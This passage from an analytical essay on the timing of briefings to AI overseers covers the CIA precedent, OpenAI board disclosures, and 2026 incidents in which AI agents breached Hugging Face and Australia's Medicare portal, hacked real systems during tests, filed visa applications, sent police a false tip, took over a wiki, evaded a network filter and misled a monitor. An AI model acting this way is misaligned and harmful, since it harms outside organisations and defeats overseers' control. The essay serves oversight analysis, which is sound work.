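The Senate intelligence committee later investigated the programme and in December 2014 published a redacted summary of its *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program*. The full study, which runs to more than 6,000 pages, remains classified. According to the summary, the committee's two leaders first heard about the interrogation techniques in September 2002, after the CIA had started using them. The CIA did not brief the other members until 6 September 2006, the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the programme.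 By then, 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody.

The study also found that the CIA had given Congress inaccurate information and impeded its oversight. Bob Graham, one of the committee's leaders, asked for more details in 2002 and did not get them. CIA staff noted in internal messages that he would soon leave the committee.

In its response of June 2013, the CIA denied having impeded Congress. It argued that the White House, not the agency, had restricted access to only the committees' leaders. It also disputed the finding that most of what it had said about the programme's effectiveness was inaccurate, though it conceded some errors. Republican members of the committee also criticised the study, which Democratic staff had prepared.

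The CIA's reply affects who was to blame for the late briefing more than how late it was. If the White House imposed the restriction, even a more candid CIA director might have been unable to inform the full committee. The 2010 changes to the covert action law address part of this problem by requiring that all members receive at least a general description. But a vague enough description might not have prompted anyone to ask about waterboarding.

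The full committee could do little about the detainees whom the CIA had already interrogated, but Congress tried to change the rules for the future. In early 2008 it passed a bill that would have limited the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual. President Bush vetoed it in March. Even after members knew about the programme, they needed either the president's agreement or enough votes to override him. President Obama ended the programme by executive order on 22 January 2009.

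The CIA made a separate decision to detain and interrogate each person, whereas the atomic bomb depended on one enormous investment. An overseer who had learned of the detention programme in 2002 could therefore have prevented most of the later cases. Internal deployment of an AI model is similar. A developer can withdraw the model on any day, so an overseer who is told about it earlier could prevent more of its use.

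The comparison has limits. The harm in the CIA's prisons came from what officials knowingly did to people, whereas an AI company may brief its overseers honestly and still be wrong about its model. The CIA's officers also controlled most of the evidence, and in 2005 they destroyed videotapes of interrogations. An AI developer's logs can give a reviewer a fuller record of what a model did than the Senate had of the CIA's interrogations, provided the developer keeps the logs and gives the reviewer access.

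## When did boards and governments learn only afterwards?

An AI developer's logs help an overseer only if someone reads them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found several incidents in their own records weeks or months after their models had caused them, and could tell the affected organisations and governments only then. In an earlier case, OpenAI executives launched a product and, according to a former director, did not tell the board.

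A delay can have two parts. The detection delay lasts from the event until the company recognises what happened, and the disclosure delay lasts from then until it tells the overseer or the affected party. A reporting deadline can shorten the disclosure delay but does little for the detection delay, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Better monitoring can shorten the detection delay.

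### ChatGPT and OpenAI's board

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, who was on the board at the time, said on a podcast in May 2024 that it had not been told in advance. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*.

Toner was explaining why she and three other directors had fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported her claim that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied to the board. She also said he had often given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, so they could not tell how well the processes worked. This charge is more serious than the one about Twitter because directors can still ask about a launch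 they learn of late, but may see no reason to ask about safety processes if they have been falsely reassured.

Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that he was disappointed Toner kept returning to these issues. He cited an independent review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that the old board did not fire Altman over product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. That finding concerns why the directors fired Altman and does not contradict Toner's account of how they learned about ChatGPT. WilmerHale blamed the firing on a breakdown in the board's relationship with Altman and a loss of trust, which fits her account fairly well.

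OpenAI's better defence is that ChatGPT was a modest project. The company presented it as a research preview, and Taylor and another director, Larry Summers, argued in The Economist in 2024 that it ran on GPT-3.5, which had already been available for more than eight months when ChatGPT launched. On this view, OpenAI had only added a chat interface to an existing model, so the board had no new capability to review. Few boards want to hear about every experiment, and hardly anyone at OpenAI expected this one to become so popular.

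The weakness of this defence is that executives decided on their own that the launch was minor. A short message to the directors would have taken almost no effort and given them a chance to disagree. ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's servers, so the board could still have ordered the company to withdraw it the next day. But about a million people signed up within five days, and withdrawing a popular product is much harder than postponing an unreleased one.

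### GPT-4 tests in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early version of GPT-4, which had not yet been released. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board to review such uses beforehand. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that the test went ahead without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test involved GPT-4, but later acknowledged that small tests had mixed in results from an early version without prior review.

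OpenAI's directors reportedly learned of the missed review by chance. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, an employee stopped one director who was leaving a long board meeting and mentioned the review, which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had not raised there.

The directors still had more options than they had with ChatGPT. The tests were small, and OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023, so they could have asked for a review of the results, a halt to the tests or a firm rule for future tests. But the tests had already reached the public before the safety board could approve or refuse them. The directors received no formal report of this and found out only because an employee told them.

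### The delays of 2026 in days

In 2026, most of the people who learned late were outside the companies. Where only the month of an event is public, the table gives the shortest and longest possible delay.

| Incident | Company recognised it | Company told those affected | Detection delay | Disclosure delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, from 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 1 day | 10 days |
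| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal, 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days | 84 days |
| First of three Anthropic test incidents, April | 24 July | 27 July | 85–114 days | 3 days | 88–117 days |
| A fourth Anthropic test incident, January | August | By September | 182–242 days | Unclear | At least 182 days |
| Anthropic agent submits a US visa application, May | Unclear | 8 October | Unclear | Unclear | 130–160 days |
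| Anthropic agents submit 19 more, August | Unclear | 8 October | Unclear | Unclear | 38–68 days |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip, 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |

In most cases where both times are known, detection took much longer than disclosure. The Medicare case is the main example of a company knowing for weeks and not telling the government concerned.

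### Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it. But an internal team had seen warning signs in late May, about six weeks before the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to.

On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders handling it did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. They fixed the problems they could see, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed. The agents began attacking Hugging Face within a week.

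This was a failed briefing inside the company. One team had seen important evidence that had not reached the people who could keep the evaluations switched off. Early July was probably the last good chance to prevent the attack, because the evaluations had already been interrupted and little would have been lost by keeping them off.

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. In the meantime, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a research cluster. By the time OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 21 July, its warning could help Hugging Face investigate and repair the damage but not prevent it. OpenAI was still able to stop the remaining runs and lock away the model mainly responsible.

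Better monitoring might have changed the outcome. OpenAI already used automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it had not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI tested this after studying what the agents did, so the system might do less well against an unfamiliar kind of attack. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Those rules address the failure of early July more directly, because a person had already noticed something wrong, and a better monitor alone would not have ensured that the right leaders heard about it.

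### The Medicare portal

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the company's other major incident of the summer at the time. An internal agent, running without a public model's usual safeguards, was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

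The Australian government counts 84 days from this access to OpenAI's first email, but it seems to have combined an American date with an Australian one. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages, places the access at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. Using Australian dates for both events, the delay was 83 days.

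After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs and learned of the access. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company then took at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia.

The message went to an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. It arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September and went unread until the following afternoon, when staff made their daily check. The public service minister, Katy Gallagher, admitted that the agency could manage the inbox better, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The inbox also attracted hoaxes, which may help explain why staff spent several days checking whether the warning was real.

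On 15 September they confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability. Services Australia reported the incident that day to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the original email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September, 13 days after the email. OpenAI was not responsible for all of that delay.

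No briefing in August or September could have undone the access, but if OpenAI had written on 12 August, Services Australia could have begun fixing the weakness in the portal about a month earlier. The weakness still seems to have been there when staff tested it in September, and someone with worse intentions could have found it in the meantime. The government would also have had more control over telling the public. In the released messages, officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

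Albanese called the delay "way too long" and said Altman had accepted that the company's procedures were not good enough. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform, even with partial information." He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates. It was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, which could uncover older incidents that took even longer to detect.

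### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Anthropic began reviewing its own records on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published an account on 30 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

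The disclosure was quick, but the earliest of these incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything themselves. Without the review, they might never have learned that somebody else's test had entered their systems. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second major AI company that month to disclose that its models had hacked real systems. The first disclosure prompted the second, which is troubling because it suggests that Anthropic could have found the incidents earlier by searching records it already had.

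The first search also missed the January incident, which Anthropic did not find until August. Anthropic then ran a much wider search, in which an automated scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. Anthropic reported that this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Some doubt remains because Claude was reviewing other Claude models' transcripts, particularly since Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors in a later test. The monitor accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated and would have missed the incident.

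Each run took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a person watching live could have stopped it partway through. The review in July could only establish what had happened. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch this behaviour. These tests had no such protection because Anthropic had removed the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and believed the models had no internet access.

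Anthropic published quickly, before it fully understood the incidents. In July it described them mainly as operational failures in which its models attacked real systems because they thought they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that Claude had ignored considerable evidence that the systems were real and had behaved recklessly. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. A regulator who read only the July account would have worried about badly configured tests and might have overlooked a problem in the model itself.

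This does not mean Anthropic should have waited. The affected organisations needed to know at once which systems Claude had entered, whatever the reason. A first notice can give the dates, systems and data involved before the cause is known.

In October Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing also told prospective investors about the four incidents, including one in which an early model obtained administrator access and viewed a person's private data, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic had already published accounts of all four, although the newspaper called them previously undisclosed. More significantly, the filing gave the length of a separate security delay, a pause of more than a month in pre-training a new base model to protect its weights and other intellectual property from theft. It warned that such pauses could delay revenue and put the company behind its competitors,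 which makes them a financial risk as well as a safety measure for a board preparing a share sale.

### Visa applications and a false tip to police

When Anthropic extended its search to less serious cases, it found that its agents had also filled in forms on real government websites. During tests, they submitted 20 incomplete applications for temporary US visas. The State Department processed none of them, and the agents did not hack its systems.

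Accounts disagree about when the AI agent filed the 20 visa applications. MeriTalk, citing The New York Times, places all 20 between May and August 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* places one in May and 19 in August of that year. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), an opinion piece, places the 19 in August 2025. The table uses the 2026 date because it has more support. If the earlier date were right, the State Department would not have heard about those applications for more than 13 months.

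The 2026 date also means most of the applications came after Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations in July. The company was still running other tests with live internet access, in some cases deliberately, to see how Claude handled real tasks. Because the stop covered only the most obviously dangerous tests, agents could still make a different kind of mistake in the others. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

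Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October. The officials had no visa to revoke or system to repair, so an earlier briefing would mainly have let them check for similar applications and ask Anthropic to stop its agents before August.

On 18 July, a Claude model made up a claim that it had seen someone near the scene of an unsolved murder and submitted it to Philadelphia's police through a website. A spam filter caught the submission before any detective read it; otherwise, investigators could have spent months on a false lead. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police nine days later. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already on public sale, so the risk of such incidents extends beyond a company's most advanced unreleased systems.

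Anthropic informed the White House and every affected agency, but kept the agencies' names private at their request. Philadelphia's police chose to announce their own case. An overseer may therefore know much more than the public does, and an affected agency can have its own reasons for keeping quiet.

On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that President Trump had created five days earlier, ordered AI companies to report such incidents immediately and repair any harm. Its statement called this "not optional" but named no penalty for failing to comply. Mandatory reporting rules were still under consideration.

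### OpenAI's reporting targets

OpenAI wrote its own reporting rules after another late disclosure. In early September 2026, outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI confirmed the day after the discovery that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

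OpenAI officials knew about the wiki incident but decided not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That is a reasonable argument against publishing every odd thing a model does, but it meant that OpenAI alone decided whether a takeover of someone else's website mattered. Existing law did not clearly settle the question either. The European Union's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the incident does not fit neatly into either category, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted.

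On 16 September the company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary system for tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour, with six reports of past cases. Any employee can flag a possible incident. The safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the tracks and their targets:

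| Track | Which cases? | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Those that need little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Those that need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, or "slow track" | Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may need to notify a third party | No fixed date |

If OpenAI had applied even the 12-day target to the Medicare incident from 12 August, it would have published by 28 August, 13 days before it emailed Services Australia. But a breach of another organisation's system belongs on the slow track, where the only promise is to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the same track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Such breaches,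 which are the cases that matter most to a government or a victim, therefore have no deadline.

The exception makes sense for publication, because details of a breach could help other attackers if OpenAI released them before the victim had repaired its systems. It does not justify delay in telling the victim privately. OpenAI could set a deadline of a day or two for the private notice and leave the public report open-ended. Kwon's promise in Sydney of immediate notification is a step towards such a deadline, but he made it three weeks after OpenAI published the framework.

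The targets cannot shorten a detection delay, either, because nobody can assign an incident to a track until someone has noticed it. One of the six cases that OpenAI disclosed in September dated from October 2025. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that a model could not find a public source for an answer, so it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite that. In another case, from April 2026, agents shared files by putting them online. The public learned of the first case more than 10 months later and of the second more than four months later.

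OpenAI's safety and alignment teams also decide whether a case deserves publication. The company warned that its first six reports were not a full account of known cases and did not show how often such behaviour occurs. A government that relied on them could learn about particular failures but not whether failures were becoming more common. OpenAI said it was working on separate proposals for reporting incidents to the US government, which could receive details that the public does not.

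## How does timing affect the power to stop or redirect a system?

Overseers who are briefed early in a model's development learn less about it. Before training, a developer can describe its plans but not what the model will be able to do. By the time test results arrive, the company has paid for most of the work and its staff may be waiting to use the model. David Collingridge, of the University of Aston's Technology Policy Unit, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, arguing that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is highly developed and widely used, and that by then it is hard to change. Writers on technology policy call this Collingridge's dilemma.

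Some of the most useful tests of a model do not exist until an earlier model has gone wrong. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to it and used them to check whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original setting, while Astra never did. A director who asked in May whether OpenAI's models would behave this way could not have been given these results.

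The other half of the dilemma is weaker for AI than for a motorway or a power station. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it in a day, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The difficulty comes from what has built up around the model by the time it is withdrawn.

### Money already spent

OpenAI built Astra in its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 computing chips (GPUs), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

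A company becomes harder to stop as it spends money on a model, even if it follows the standard economic advice to ignore past spending and compare only future costs with future benefits. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to make and will earn $1.5 billion after running costs. Before training, the company expects to gain $500 million, so it should cancel the project if it puts the cost of the danger at $600 million. Once it has spent $900 million, it can spend another $100 million to earn $1.5 billion, a gain of $1.4 billion, so the same danger is no longer reason enough to cancel.

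People may also reason badly. In Staw (1976), *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, 240 business students played an executive at a company with falling profits. About half chose which of two divisions, consumer or industrial products, would get an extra $10 million for research and development. The rest read that somebody else had chosen. The scenario then moved forward five years, and students learned either that the chosen division had recovered while the other was still losing money, or the opposite. Each student then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

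Students who had chosen which division to fund first gave it 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) if it had done badly, but only 46.0% (about $9 million) if it had done well. Psychologists call this tendency escalation of commitment, and students who had not made the first choice showed less of it. If the tendency holds for AI companies, the executives who approved a training run are the wrong people to judge bad news about it, and an overseer who had no part in the approval should judge it better.

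Later researchers have struggled to repeat the result. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, obtained Staw's original materials and changed the decision to one about advertising or product design. Across seven comparisons with 365 students, those who got bad news reinvested 54.1% on average, and those who got good news reinvested 55.2%. The only two comparisons that differed in the direction Staw found used quarterly instead of annual figures. People may persist longer when they think a choice has not had time to work, but those two differences were small enough to be due to chance.

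Armstrong and colleagues also point to an earlier replication that used the original research decision, in which 96 students reinvested just 46% after bad news. Their more basic objection is that Staw's students had too little information to work out which division was the better investment. The experiment could therefore show that people decided differently after bad news, but not that their decisions were mistaken.

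Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers repeated Staw's experiment in Polish with a sample 50% larger, and published the result in Economics and Business Review (2021). Their participants gave more to whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. Staw had asked students to justify their first choice in writing, but Białek and colleagues left that step out, which might have affected the result. A chief executive usually has to justify a huge training run to a board and investors, so Staw's version is closer to real life in this respect.

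*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found "partial support" for Staw. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a page in FORRT's database of replications, lists another attempt, from 2022, with mixed results.

There is better evidence for a related effect, in which money already spent makes people more likely to carry on, whoever spent it. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, pooled 100 results. For decisions about whether to continue a project, they found a moderate average effect of 0.443 standard deviations. The effect was larger when a long time had passed between the first investment and the next decision. But the results varied widely, and most came from invented scenarios. Only three samples consisted of non-students experienced in economic decisions, so the average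 is a weak guide to how an AI company's directors would behave.

In an experiment with 100 business students, McCain (1986) found that people who at first put more into a failing investment later pulled back, and that they escalated less when they could put the money elsewhere. A director who proposes another use for the computing power may therefore be more persuasive than one who only objects. But the people around an executive may reward persistence. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the course*, found that observers entrusted 29% more money to people who had stuck with a course of action. A chief executive who halts a training run could lose some of that trust, even when halting it is right.

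### Customers, staff and rivals

An overseer who raises a concern after a company announces a launch date is asking for much more than one who raises it earlier, because a delay would then break a public promise. When OpenAI slowed Astra on 7 August, outsiders did not know when it planned to release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company could add weeks of work without disappointing customers who had planned around a date. Shareholders add to the pressure against delay. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue, as part of about 94 pages of risk factors, according to Hindustan Times.

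Staff come to depend on a model before customers do. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Its researchers relied on these models, so it had to restore some access. It brought back a more limited and secure way to run code "fairly quickly", then reviewed each job separately to decide whether it could resume. A significant number of jobs were still waiting when OpenAI described this in mid-August.

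This dependence could soon make stopping a model riskier as well as more expensive. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work before long, including defending against other models. If one of those models proved untrustworthy, withdrawing it could leave a gap in the defenses against the others. An overseer would need to know what a model was protecting before ordering it shut down.

At any moment, a competitor can change how much a developer would lose by pausing. If a developer believes it is six months ahead, it can use one of those months for safety work and still expect to lead. If a rival then launches something better, the developer could lose customers by pausing for the same month. An overseer cannot predict this, because the rival's model is secret too. Overseers therefore take a risk when they put off a difficult decision in the hope that pausing will be easier later.

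### Too little time to test

A briefing can come before a decision and still leave too little time to learn anything new. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was well timed, because staff could not use the model in tools that let it act on its own until the review was over. The model passed, and its system card describes the review's setup, findings and limitations. In 24 hours, reviewers can run existing tests and look into a few surprises, but they have little time to design a new test, run it and debate what the result means.

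OpenAI's work on Astra gives an idea of how long that takes. On 7 August, when the company announced its concern, it knew only that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September it had much stronger evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, staff also built a test from 20 serious flaws in V8 that had become public more recently. V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested it against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found ways to take control of both.

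OpenAI took 25 days to reach a firm conclusion after that announcement, with its own staff and full access to a model it had built. The same work would barely have fit within the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows. Government testers might need longer because they would first have to learn how the model behaved.

### One model, three briefings

A hypothetical schedule shows how these pressures combine. A developer starts pre-training the $1 billion model on 1 February. Pre-training costs $600 million. Reinforcement learning ends in mid-June and costs another $250 million. Staff start using the model on 1 July. Testing, safeguards and launch preparations then cost $50 million a month for three months, and trusted partners get the model on 1 October. The developer still expects to earn $1.5 billion.

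| | Before training (25 January) | Before internal use (24 June) | 30 days before release (1 September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already spent | Almost nothing | $850 million | $950 million |
| Still to spend | $1 billion | $150 million | $50 million |
| Expected gain from finishing | $500 million | $1.35 billion | $1.45 billion |
| What can the overseer learn? | The model's planned size, data and security | The first tests of the trained model | Fuller tests and records of two months' use by staff |
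| What is still open? | Whether to train the model at all, and how | Whether staff may use it, which staff, and for what | The release date, the first customers and the safeguards, and whether staff keep their access |
| What is too late to prevent? | Nothing | The original training | The training, and anything the model did in July and August |

Suppose the overseer worries that the model will be too good at hacking. In January the developer could leave some material out of the training data, or plan stronger security in case the model is dangerous. In June it could keep the model away from sensitive systems and train it further to refuse harmful requests. In September it could add filters for customers and choose the first customers carefully, but the model would already have been inside the company for two months.

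An overseer briefed in June must weigh the model's danger against almost as large a financial gain as one briefed in September. To justify cancelling the model in January, an overseer must think the danger outweighs a gain of $500 million. By June the gain is 2.7 times as large, and by September it has grown only another 7%. But in June staff have not started using the model, so the overseer can still prevent harm from internal use.

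A delay is much easier to justify than a cancellation. If the model would earn $100 million a month for 15 months before a successor replaced it, a month's delay would cost the developer roughly $100 million whichever of the three dates it was decided on, while the evidence would keep improving. An overseer who hears late is therefore in a poor position to end a project but can still make a good case for pausing it.

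The figures don't include harm to people outside the company, which a regulator may care about more than the developer does. A regulator could ignore the expected earnings when deciding, but it would still face a company with far more to lose in September than in January.

### How quickly a briefing goes out of date

Delay also affects how well an old briefing describes the company's current models. One common measure of an AI system's ability is the length of the tasks it can complete, counted by how long they would take a skilled person. Assume that this length doubles every four months. After *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/4):

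| Age of the briefing | Growth | If the best model could do 10-hour tasks, it can now do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 12-hour tasks |
| Three months | 1.7 times | 17-hour tasks |
| Seven months | 3.4 times | 34-hour tasks |

California's summaries of risk from internal use are due every three months by default. The information in one of Anthropic's risk reports could be about seven months old before the next one appears. How much AI systems improve between reports depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. If it were seven months, the length of tasks they can complete would grow by a factor of only 1.1 in 30 days and 1.3 in a quarter.

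Real progress is also less smooth than the formula. A company's best model may stay the same for weeks until a much stronger one replaces it, so a briefing could be accurate one day and badly out of date the next. A briefing about a single finished model goes out of date more slowly, although new tools can let even that model do more. Longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous. The formula is most useful as a warning to anyone who approves "our current models" without asking what will replace them before the next meeting.

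### Cases in which companies stopped or changed course

Late briefings can still leave some power to stop or redirect a system. Several times in 2026, companies interrupted work on models they had largely paid for. The table also includes two decisions from earlier stages for comparison.

| What changed? | Who decided? | At what stage? | What prompted it? | Did staff keep using the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
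| Mythos Preview had to pass a 24-hour review, February | Anthropic | Before internal use | A new company procedure | Yes, after it passed |
| Pre-training started or continued more than a month late | Anthropic | Pre-training | Fear that someone could steal the weights or other secrets | There was no finished model to use |
| RL training stopped for two weeks, announced on 18 August | OpenAI | Late training of models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack, along with early evidence about Astra | Yes, with restrictions |
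| GPT-6 Astra launched with limits on its cyber abilities, 3 September | OpenAI | Release | The finding that Astra was Critical | Yes |
| Training, testing and tool use stopped for the most capable models, late September | OpenAI | Several stages at once | Agents that had got around their restrictions | Mostly not with tools, while the pause lasted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra lost its planned October release, reported on 28 September | OpenAI | Shortly before release | Internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its limits | Not publicly known |

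OpenAI's August pause was partial. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for such a company, but it excludes the cost of the research OpenAI delayed, for which OpenAI gave no figure.

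Astra stayed in use, but from 7 August OpenAI monitored every use of the model with tools and required its strictest security for any work involving it. Some of Astra's training and testing met the new standard and went ahead. The rest had to wait, and safety research had priority in the move to the secure systems.

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, while it was still holding back some smaller experiments. This could be because the most expensive project was the hardest to keep on hold, or because OpenAI worked on security for its most important run first. The company said it resumed the run after putting the new requirements in place, and outsiders cannot tell how much the cost of waiting influenced the date.

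OpenAI, not the White House, decided to slow Astra. An official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release. Axios thought this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its cyber abilities. The briefing gave officials time to prepare for Astra, but they knew about the delay only because OpenAI chose to tell them.

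OpenAI redirected Astra at launch instead of stopping it. A small group of testers got its most advanced cyber abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more people working on defence through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a model that refused more. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its cyber rules, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made these changes after the main training, which shows that a late decision can alter what customers receive. However, 8.5% of the requests still got past the model's refusals.

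During the pause in late September, OpenAI said it would stop other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, so its own staff could do less with them than in August. Reports differ on the cause. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's own report, traced it to an agent in training that got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

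Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. At the start of that month, OpenAI had called the original Astra its "most aligned model to date" and stressed how well it stayed within its permitted limits. A director who expected the same of the next version would have been proved wrong within weeks. OpenAI could still cancel the release at that point, but an earlier briefing based on the original Astra would have given it less reason to do so.

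Anthropic delayed pre-training for security against theft, at the stage when it had spent the least on the new model. The model could not yet have produced a worrying result. Hindustan Times, citing the company's share-sale filing, does not name the model or say whether the board took part. The delay shows that early stops are possible when someone can identify the problem in advance, but stopping this early because of an ability that nobody has seen is much harder.

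In every case in the table, the developer made the decision. OpenAI's two accounts of the August pause and Astra's launch do not name the executives or committee responsible, so it is unclear whether the board used its power to reverse a decision. The people who stopped the work could get information directly from staff and had the authority to act on it at once. An outside overseer with the same information on the same day might have been unable to act. Washington forced changes to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 only after release or shortly before it. Truman could also halt the atomic bombing late because he had the legal power to do so.

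These cases also overstate how often late warnings work, because companies have more reason to announce a pause than to announce that they considered one and carried on. Outsiders can't count how often staff raised a concern late and executives went ahead anyway. Most of the changes were delays or restrictions, which fits the invented schedule, and none of the accounts describes a company permanently abandoning a trained model.

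Internal use was the hardest thing to stop. GPT-6.1 Astra stayed in use throughout August, and Mythos Preview passed its review and then did a wide range of work inside Anthropic. OpenAI restricted how its staff could use frontier models after the Hugging Face attack, but it announced a broad stop on tool use by its most capable models only in September, after further failures. An overseer with power only over public release could have kept Astra from customers but would have had no right to ask whether OpenAI's staff were still using it.

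## Who should be told, and how early?

A lawmaker who wants an outside overseer to be able to act as quickly as a developer's own executives has to settle what triggers a briefing, who receives it, whether the company can refuse, and whether the recipient can stop the work. By December 2026 members of Congress, a nonprofit and OpenAI's chief scientist had all proposed answers:

| Proposal | What triggers it? | Who is told? | Binding? | Can anyone stop the work? | Latest known status |
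|---|---|---|---|---|---|
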